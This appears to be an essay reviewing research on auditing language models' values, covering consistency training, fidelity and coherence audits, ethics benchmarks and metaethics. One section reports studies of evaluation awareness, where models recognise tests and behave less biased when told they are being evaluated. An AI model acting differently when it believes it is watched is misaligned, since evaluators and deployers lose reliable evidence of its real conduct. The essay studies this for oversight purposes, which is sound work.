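More capable models generally do better on these tests. The newest models passed the economists' checks, and the proprietary models had less response bias than the open-weight ones. The larger models that Mazeika and colleagues tested had more coherent preferences, were more decisive, and gave more consistent answers to variations of the same comparison. Someone who believes that models have stable values can reasonably attribute many of the poor results to weak models.

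Greater consistency doesn't have to come from better judgement, however. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, on 156 dilemmas from classic novels, using a solver to check that no action could satisfy both duties as the researchers had encoded them. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the arguments it preferred. The researchers then tested it on other material:

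| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more decisive but more likely to accept the user's framing. If someone asked how to punish a friend for a betrayal, for example, it would be more likely to suggest a punishment without questioning whether there had been a betrayal. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that training a model to reach verdicts teaches it to use the premise in the prompt, because that is the nearest one available. Putting a few worked examples in the untrained model's prompt had a similar effect. With those examples, its verdicts changed with the order of the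 options only 2.1% of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

Although training made the model more consistent in other ways, its choice of the better of two arguments changed with their order more often than before (38.5% against 29.9%), which is poor evidence of a stable disposition. But the study covers one small model, with a single training run for each version, and the changes in the framing and fable results are only a few percentage points. The claim that judgement got no better also depends on the tests' own standards, such as an official moral for each fable.

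### When a model takes the situation for a test

A nurse may tell fewer comforting lies while an inspector is on the ward. Psychologists have long known that people in experiments respond to cues about what the experimenter is looking for. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes something similar in models playing characters. One sceptical character asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework". This is only an illustration, because each character answered every question in one long conversation, which made the purpose easier to guess.

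If models respond differently when they think they are being tested, their scores can be repeatable and still poorly predict how they behave in ordinary use. Researchers call a model's recognition of tests "evaluation awareness". The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between how often a model mentions being tested without prompting and how well it can tell tests from ordinary use when asked. Some awareness may be unavoidable, because a model could reasonably suspect a test if it faces a high-stakes task that nobody yet gives to models in ordinary use.

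*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. The classifiers scored above 0.7 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models' internal states differ between the two kinds of prompt, but it doesn't show that the difference affects the models' behavior.

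*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values can bias their answers, provides more direct evidence. In one task, the prompt contained a note about a donation, and the researchers measured how far the note biased the answer. When they opened the prompt by saying it was part of an evaluation, the bias fell in almost all the models tested. Models that recognise a test could therefore look less biased than they usually are. Most models showed little sign of recognising this test without being told, although some developers release only summaries of their models' reasoning, which may omit such signs.

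Asking a model whether it is in a test doesn't establish whether it would have thought so unasked. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of how AI agents respond to criminal instructions, added a request to say whether the scenario was a test or real use. Claude Sonnet 4 consistently said it was a test, and GPT-5.2 said so in seven runs out of ten. But the transcripts showed models treating the request itself as a sign of a test, so their answers don't show whether they had recognised the original experiment as one.

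Telling models that they are in real use doesn't reliably convince them either. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told this still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%. Researchers can instead compare tests with records of real work. The AI Security Institute collected such records from its staff's use of Claude Code, a programming assistant. These records help with tests of programming agents, but programming sessions will seldom contain a choice between telling a frightened patient the truth and sparing them distress.

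## Whether an audit can do without a normative standard

Suppose a hospital had complete records of what a language model tells patients, and the model never suspected it was being tested. The hospital could use the records for a fidelity audit, which checks whether a model's conduct matches the values it states. A coherence audit checks whether its choices agree with one another, and a correctness audit checks whether its values are good. A model that says it puts flattery above truth, and flatters everybody, would pass the fidelity and coherence audits, but most people would say it fails the correctness audit.

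A correctness audit needs a normative standard because somebody has to say which values are good. It is less clear whether the other audits need one. An auditor might make a moral choice when interpreting a word or picking the cases to study, even without asking whether the model's values are good.

### Auditing the claim "I value honesty"

Say that two systems, A and B, both profess to value honesty. An auditor reads 1,000 answers from each and finds at most one lapse in any answer:

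| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 10 | 30 |
| Misleading omissions | 60 | 10 |
| All lapses | 70 | 40 |

If honesty only means not making false statements, A is more honest. If misleading omissions count equally, B is. If an omission has weight *w* and a false statement has weight 1, the weighted totals are

$$L_A=10+60w,\qquad L_B=30+10w$$

The totals are equal when *w*, the weight of an omission relative to a false statement, is 0.4. An auditor who sets *w* at a third will therefore favour A (30 against B's 33.3), and one who sets it at a half will favour B (35 against A's 40). Reading more answers would make the counts more precise but wouldn't determine the right value of *w*.

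A fidelity audit compares conduct with a statement, so the auditor needs to know what "honest" meant in that statement and doesn't have to settle what honesty *ought* to include. An anthropologist can similarly find out whether villagers keep a fast without believing that anyone ought to fast. The auditor can use the developer's definition, if one was published, or ask the system which examples it would count as dishonest. If neither gives a clear meaning, the auditor can adopt a dictionary definition as a convention. But an auditor who counts misleading omissions as dishonest because they are as bad as lies has made a moral choice.

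Identifying a misleading omission is partly empirical, since the auditor can show readers an answer and ask what they now believe. But every answer leaves something out, and almost any answer will lead some reader to a false conclusion. A patient who wrongly concludes that an operation is safe has been misled about something important, unlike one who wrongly concludes that the surgeon trained in Leeds. The auditor could ask patients what they wanted to know, but using their wishes to decide what a model should have told them is a further, normative step.

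The mix of situations affects the result too, as it did for the nurse. Suppose a system is honest in 99% of routine conversations but only 60% of conversations with frightened patients. Its overall honesty rate is 98.2% if frightened patients make up 2% of the sample, and 79.5% if they make up half. An auditor who wants to know how the system behaves on a particular ward has an epistemic reason (one to do with finding out the truth) to sample that ward's conversations at random. Giving frightened patients extra weight because it is worse to lie to them is a moral choice, which the auditor can avoid by reporting the two rates separately.

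The auditor must also decide how much weight to give each lapse. Counting every false statement equally is itself a choice of weights, and it gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as insincere praise for a poem. An auditor who only wants to know whether the system values honesty could instead weight lapses by how well they predict other lapses. That is an epistemic choice, whereas weighting lapses by the harm they do requires a view about which harms matter.

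Finally, if the auditor has to certify B rather than just compare it with A, they must say how many lapses are acceptable. Suppose the hospital allows false statements in at most 4% of answers. B's rate is 3% in a sample of 1,000 answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to just over 4%. Whether this is good enough depends on how much worse it would be to approve a system that exceeds the limit than to reject one that doesn't. In LSE's *Value-Added Science*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls the role of values in setting the required level of evidence "inductive risk". The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested in the 1950s that scientists could report probabilities and leave such decisions to others. The auditor could do this too, but the hospital would still have to decide.

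Moral choices can enter at every step of a fidelity audit, but the auditor can often rely instead on the speaker's own meaning, a convention or an epistemic norm. The moral choices that remain are mostly about which lapses are important enough to count, and none of them requires the auditor to decide whether honesty is good.

### Thick concepts and measures of welfare

Philosophers call concepts such as honesty and cruelty "thick" because they describe and evaluate at once. Hare thought one could always separate the description from the evaluation. If he was right, an auditor could measure the descriptive part of honesty and ignore the rest.

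Hilary Putnam's 2002 book on the collapse of the fact-value dichotomy rejects the view that the descriptive meaning of a word like "cruel" can be separated from its evaluative meaning. In a passage quoted in the Mises Review, he says that nobody can state the descriptive meaning of "cruel" without using that word or a synonym. The same seems true of "honest". "Makes no false statements" is descriptive but omits too much. "Leaves out nothing important" covers more, but "important" is an evaluative word.

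Still, applying a thick concept requires understanding what its users care about, but not sharing their concern. A historian can learn which remarks a duelling aristocrat would have found dishonourable, and even predict his reaction to a new one, while thinking the code absurd. An auditor could learn a developer's concept of honesty in the same way. Millgram, in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, also doubts that our use of thick concepts is enough to refute the distinction between facts and values, although he rejects it on other grounds.

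First Things' *Fact/Value Dichotomy* summarises another of Putnam's arguments. Scientists prefer coherent and simple theories, but they can't check whether such theories are more often true, because they have no way to identify the true ones without relying on that preference. If this is right, no audit is free of values. For example, an auditor might conclude that B's 30 false statements are mistakes and not lies because that is the simplest explanation for all of them. But a preference for simple explanations doesn't commit the auditor to any view about whether lying is wrong.

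Welfare researchers have faced this problem for longer. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claims" for empirical generalisations about things whose definitions rely on a normative standard, such as well-being, health and freedom. "Unemployment lowers well-being" is a mixed claim, and "B is more honest than A" closely resembles one. One could make the honesty claim conditional, as in "if an omission has more than 0.4 of the weight of a false statement, B is more honest". But Alexandrova thinks science should keep mixed claims and develop principles for using them legitimately.

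Her principles include stating value judgements openly, checking whether disagreements about them affect the result, and consulting the people concerned. The comparison of A with B fails the check on disagreement because the result depends on *w*. But a third system that made five false statements and five misleading omissions would be more honest than both A and B at every weight, so people who disagree about omissions could all accept that result. The hospital could also ask patients how much they mind omissions before choosing between A and B.

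In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova argues that the legitimacy of such a science depends on treating value judgements openly and including the relevant parties, rather than on getting well-being "right". This is a good defence of fidelity audits, since people who reject the auditor's definition can see what the result depends on. It is not enough for a correctness audit, because a standard that patients and managers openly agreed on could still be cruel.

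She also criticizes how psychologists validate questionnaires. According to *Is Well-being a Number?*, they mostly compare a questionnaire with similar ones or with readily observable behaviour, which hides the value judgements. Tests of language models can have the same fault. If two tests of honesty count only false statements, both will rate A as more honest than B, and this agreement will look like evidence that both are valid.

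### Benchmarks and right answers

A benchmark is a dataset with a metric for scoring a system's performance on it. In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody can build one for ethics. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people choose who should die in an unavoidable car accident, for example the passengers or the pedestrians. Some researchers have proposed using such dilemmas to test machines. A self-driving car that matched the average choice would score highly, but the score would measure agreement with the players. To conclude that the car chose rightly, one would have to infer what it ought to do from what people say they want. Philosophers also devised such dilemmas to bring out conflicts between moral theories, which makes them poorly suited to supplying correct answers.

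The general form of the argument is that a benchmark needs a ground truth, or set of correct answers, so a researcher who scores a model's ethics assumes that moral facts exist and that people can know them. If emotivism is true, even an ideal benchmark could measure only agreement with people's attitudes. If the error theory is true, no moral claim could serve as a correct answer.

LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a computer can learn to recognise unicorns even though there aren't any. They reply that the pictures of unicorns are real and that people largely agree about what a unicorn looks like. One could similarly test a model's knowledge of social conventions, but that would test something other than ethics.

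They don't claim to know that moral realism is false, so this part of their argument shows only that ethics benchmarks rest on a disputed assumption. They also argue that such benchmarks are impossible even if realism is true, because a model can meet endlessly many situations that no dataset contains, including rare ones where a mistake would be disastrous. But a driving test has the same limitation and still provides some evidence about who can drive. The second argument therefore shows that no score can guarantee good conduct, but it doesn't show that no benchmark can measure it.

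LaCroix and Luccioni recommend asking how well a system matches certain values, and whose values they are. This is sensible, and it makes the task much more like a fidelity audit. But whoever chooses the values still faces a normative question, as LaCroix and Luccioni recognise. They say that even if utilitarianism were correct, we would have to ask whose utility to count.

Other faults in benchmarks have little to do with metaethics. ETHICS is a widely cited dataset with separate categories for utilitarianism, deontology (the family of theories that emphasises duties) and virtue ethics. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, relabelled 100 random prompts from each category. In the utilitarian category, which asks which of two scenarios is more pleasant, they disagreed with the original label on 19% of the pairs. They judged that 17% of the utilitarian prompts and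 8% of the deontological ones needed more context. A further 18% of the deontological prompts didn't test ethical reasoning, because knowing what is physically impossible was enough to answer them.

The 19% disagreement rate is much higher than the 3.3% average error rate that LaCroix and Luccioni cite for commonly used datasets. But a disagreement isn't necessarily an error in the original label, since it isn't obvious that two people with philosophical training know better than the original labellers which of two evenings is more pleasant. The prompts about physical impossibilities are a clearer failure, because they don't test ethics no matter which moral theory is true.

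Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also object that the categories don't separate the theories. The deontological prompts test whether a model can follow certain rules, but some utilitarians also recommend following the rules with the best consequences. A model could therefore get a perfect score for deontology while applying a utilitarian theory. This objection depends on what the theories claim, but not on which of them is correct.

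### What choices leave undetermined

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that data about behaviour can't determine what a system ought to value. This is an objection to doing without labels by inferring people's values from their choices and comparing a model with the result. Someone may pick one answer over another out of deep commitment, on a whim, to conform to other people, because they misunderstood the options, or to influence what the system learns. The recorded choice is the same in every case, and Spizzirri claims that no amount of further behavioural data would show which reason was behind it.

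This conflates two problems. Whether someone chose on a whim is a descriptive question, and more evidence can help answer it. A researcher could repeat the question a week later, explain the options again, or require the person to give something up for their choice. None of this would show that the person's commitment was good. That is the problem of deriving "ought" from "is", which affects correctness audits but not fidelity audits, because a fidelity audit doesn't require anyone to derive a norm from the data.

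Spizzirri anticipates the reply that researchers could assume people have a utility function, a single scale that ranks every outcome, and estimate it from data. He objects that this assumption is itself normative. The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no weighting of them is correct. A system can keep several objectives separate for a while, but when it acts it has to favour one. This argument would count against an auditor who claimed to have found the correct rate for trading truthfulness against care, but not against one who only reports the rate at which a particular model trades them.

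Another of Spizzirri's arguments does affect fidelity audits. He imagines a developer who trains a system to value transparency, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparency" could now mean clear explanation or faithful explanation, and nobody had needed to choose between them when the developer adopted the word. An auditor would have to decide which one the system professed. Spizzirri's main conclusion is that specifications of value fail when people stop revising them, and this example supports it better than the argument from behavioural data does.

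### Audits against a developer's own text

Auditors could avoid much of this trouble by testing a model against the principles its developer has published. The developer has already chosen the values, so the auditor only has to check whether the model follows them. A regulator or customer could use the result without endorsing the principles, just as an accountant can check a firm's books against accounting rules that the accountant would have written differently.

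An audit that measures a model against a written specification is only as good as the specification. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compares the responses of twelve models in more than 300,000 scenarios where a model has to favour one value over another. It reports that the specifications contain contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and guidance too coarse to distinguish better responses from worse ones. Violations of the specifications were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly.

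If a developer tells a model to be fully candid and never to distress a patient, the model can't do both when a frightened patient asks about the risk. An auditor who marks its answer as a violation has decided which principle comes first. The auditor could avoid that decision by reporting that the instructions conflict. Disagreement among models helps the auditor find passages that may need clarifying, but whoever rewrites them has to decide what the model should do.

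Compliance with a text also doesn't make a model moral. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, note that some researchers stipulate a set of moral norms and call an agent's behaviour moral if it complies with them. In their view, calling an agent moral has to rest on moral categories such as moral rightness and moral reasons. They discuss a toy problem called "Cake or Death", in which an artificial agent isn't sure whether the ethical thing to do is to bake people a cake or kill them. In one of the two possible situations, killing three people earns a reward of 3 and is, by the stipulated standard, the morally right act. An audit could confirm that the agent complied perfectly, but this wouldn't explain why the designers had chosen that standard.

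### Structure without content

A coherence audit still needs a normative standard, even though it doesn't rely on a text or on anything the model professes, because two choices conflict only if the cases are alike in every way that matters morally. Suppose a model tells calm patients the truth but reassures frightened ones instead. An auditor who thinks fear makes no moral difference will call this inconsistent. One who thinks it does will see a consistent policy of sparing frightened patients.

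Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, try to keep such judgements to a minimum. They test whether a model's choices satisfy four conditions:

- Stability (*S*): rewording a scenario shouldn't change the choice.
- Monotonicity (*M*): as the stakes rise, the choice may change, but it shouldn't change back.
- Decisiveness (*D*): the model shouldn't choose almost at random.
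- Pareto viability (*P*): the model should take an option that every stakeholder prefers and every relevant authority permits.

For the last two, if *p̄* is how often a model picks a given action at level *j* of the stakes, and *c* is how often it picks the option that everyone prefers, the scores are

$$D=1-\frac{4}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\bar p_j(1-\bar p_j),\qquad P=2c-1$$

where *J* is the number of levels. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four, with a negative *P* counted as 0:

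$$C=\big(S\cdot M\cdot D\cdot\max(0,P)\big)^{1/4}$$

The researchers gave nine models three scenarios. In one, an agent at a financial firm can either answer a customer's question about data policies directly or only supply a link, and its instructions say to prefer the link. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered directly, and Kimi K2.6 followed the instructions 85–90% of the time. Claude scored 0.81 and Kimi 0.80, so the test doesn't favor either policy. Claude lost marks because it sometimes still answered directly when the firm's lawyers said the internal documents contained errors and the customer preferred the link. Its *P* of 0.43 means it took the option everyone preferred in about 72% of such cases.

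No model did well in all three scenarios. At one level of the stakes, rewording a scenario changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points. Hardly anyone thinks the wording of these scenarios should matter so much, so this is a serious fault by almost any moral standard. Libert and colleagues conclude that alignment, the attempt to make AI systems follow human values or intentions, can't yet meaningfully apply to such agents. That conclusion seems too strong to base on three scenarios, particularly as Llama 3.3 scored 1.00 on one of them.

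Libert and colleagues call Pareto viability their framework's "only normative commitment", and admit that people could contest their judgements about which authorities are legitimate. But the other conditions involve normative commitments too. Imagine a nurse who mentions trivial risks because they frighten nobody, keeps quiet about moderate ones because they would only cause worry, and discloses grave ones because patients need to prepare. As the risk rises, the nurse discloses, conceals and discloses again, which breaks monotonicity, so *M* and the whole score are 0. Libert and colleagues could reply that fear is a second morally relevant feature and that they test monotonicity only when a single feature changes, but they would then have to know which features are morally relevant.

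Decisiveness raises a similar problem. If two patients have equal claims to the last bed, tossing a coin may be the fairest way to choose, but a system that did this would get a *D* of 0. The conditions therefore rest on moral assumptions, though mostly ones that people with very different values share. They also allow terrible policies. In the chemical leak scenario, a model that always waited for legal review, even when the leak threatened a school, could score 1 if it acted correctly in the cases where everyone agreed.

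### Performance and competence

Libert and colleagues say their score measures moral competence, a term they take from Haas and colleagues, who distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for appropriate reasons). But the test by Libert and colleagues records only what a model chooses, not why, so a model that always presses the same button unless told otherwise can appear fully competent. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) draws a stricter distinction between conforming to norms and having a morality of one's own, which he thinks requires the ability to derive and revise moral principles.

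Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) do examine reasons in *Discerning What Matters*. They asked six models and a group of ordinary people to identify the morally relevant features of short scenarios, weigh those features, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. Several hundred members of the public then compared pairs of responses on each of these tasks.

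On 12 scenarios from published research, no model did significantly worse than the human responses on any task. GPT-4o's coefficient for identifying relevant features was 0.33, which means raters would prefer its response to the human one about 58% of the time. A second experiment used 12 new scenarios containing irrelevant details, of the kind that can obscure what matters in real life. On these, three models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coefficient was −0.35, which means raters would prefer its response about 41% of the time.

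Kilov and colleagues take this to show that ordinary tests spare the model part of the task by leaving out everything irrelevant. That is plausible, though the comparison wasn't quite even, because they used the best of several human responses to each scenario but the first response from each model. The models are also old now, so the result is better evidence about how to design a test than about current systems.

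Kilov and colleagues scored models against the responses of ordinary people, not an ethicist baseline as Libert and colleagues say, and the raters were members of the public. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues also collected responses from professional philosophers, which the raters judged no better than those of ordinary people. This could mean that philosophers have no special moral skill, or that the public doesn't recognise it. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities without some other standard of good moral reasoning.

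Kilov and colleagues criticise tests that reward a model for predicting popular verdicts. They point out that a system that predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes. The raters in their study judged the quality of reasoning instead of just the verdict, which is an improvement, but popular opinion about reasoning can be mistaken too. We can check an arithmetic answer without asking what most people think of it. Nobody has a comparable check on which features of a scenario are morally relevant, so a test of competence in this sense depends on somebody's moral judgement.

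### What three metaethical views imply

A reductive naturalist can accept all three audits as empirical investigations. If goodness is pleasure, a correctness audit would measure how much pleasure a model's conduct produces and compare it with the alternatives. If goodness is what informed people would value, even the Moral Machine could provide some evidence, since people's actual opinions are a rough guide to their informed ones. LaCroix and Luccioni's complaint about inferring "ought" from "is" would then be that a premise is missing, and this naturalist claims to supply it by saying what goodness is. But the audit wouldn't test that premise, so the naturalist should state it at the start and defend it separately.

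Expressivists should have no objection to fidelity and coherence audits as descriptions of behaviour, whether or not a language model has attitudes to express. They would say that the auditor in a correctness audit takes a stand rather than discovering a fact about value. Ayer would have said that the labels in an ethics benchmark are neither true nor false. Blackburn could call a label true in his undemanding sense and, like a moral realist, mark a model's defence of cruelty as incorrect. So LaCroix and Luccioni are too quick to conclude that there can be nothing to benchmark if moral realism is false. Blackburn would have to admit that someone with different attitudes would mark the answers differently, but he could still say that this person was wrong.

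Error theorists hold that every moral judgement is false, so if they audited models for the correctness of their moral judgements, the best model would be one that made none. A hospital would not want such a model. Error theorists should instead recommend asking whether a model serves people's actual aims, such as patients' wish to know their chances.

Fidelity audits are still possible if the error theory is true, provided the auditor defines "honest" descriptively and reports how often the model meets that definition. Coherence audits are possible too, since an error theorist can still recognise a contradiction. Olson could conclude from the records that the model will probably mislead the next patient, and leave the hospital to decide whether it objects.
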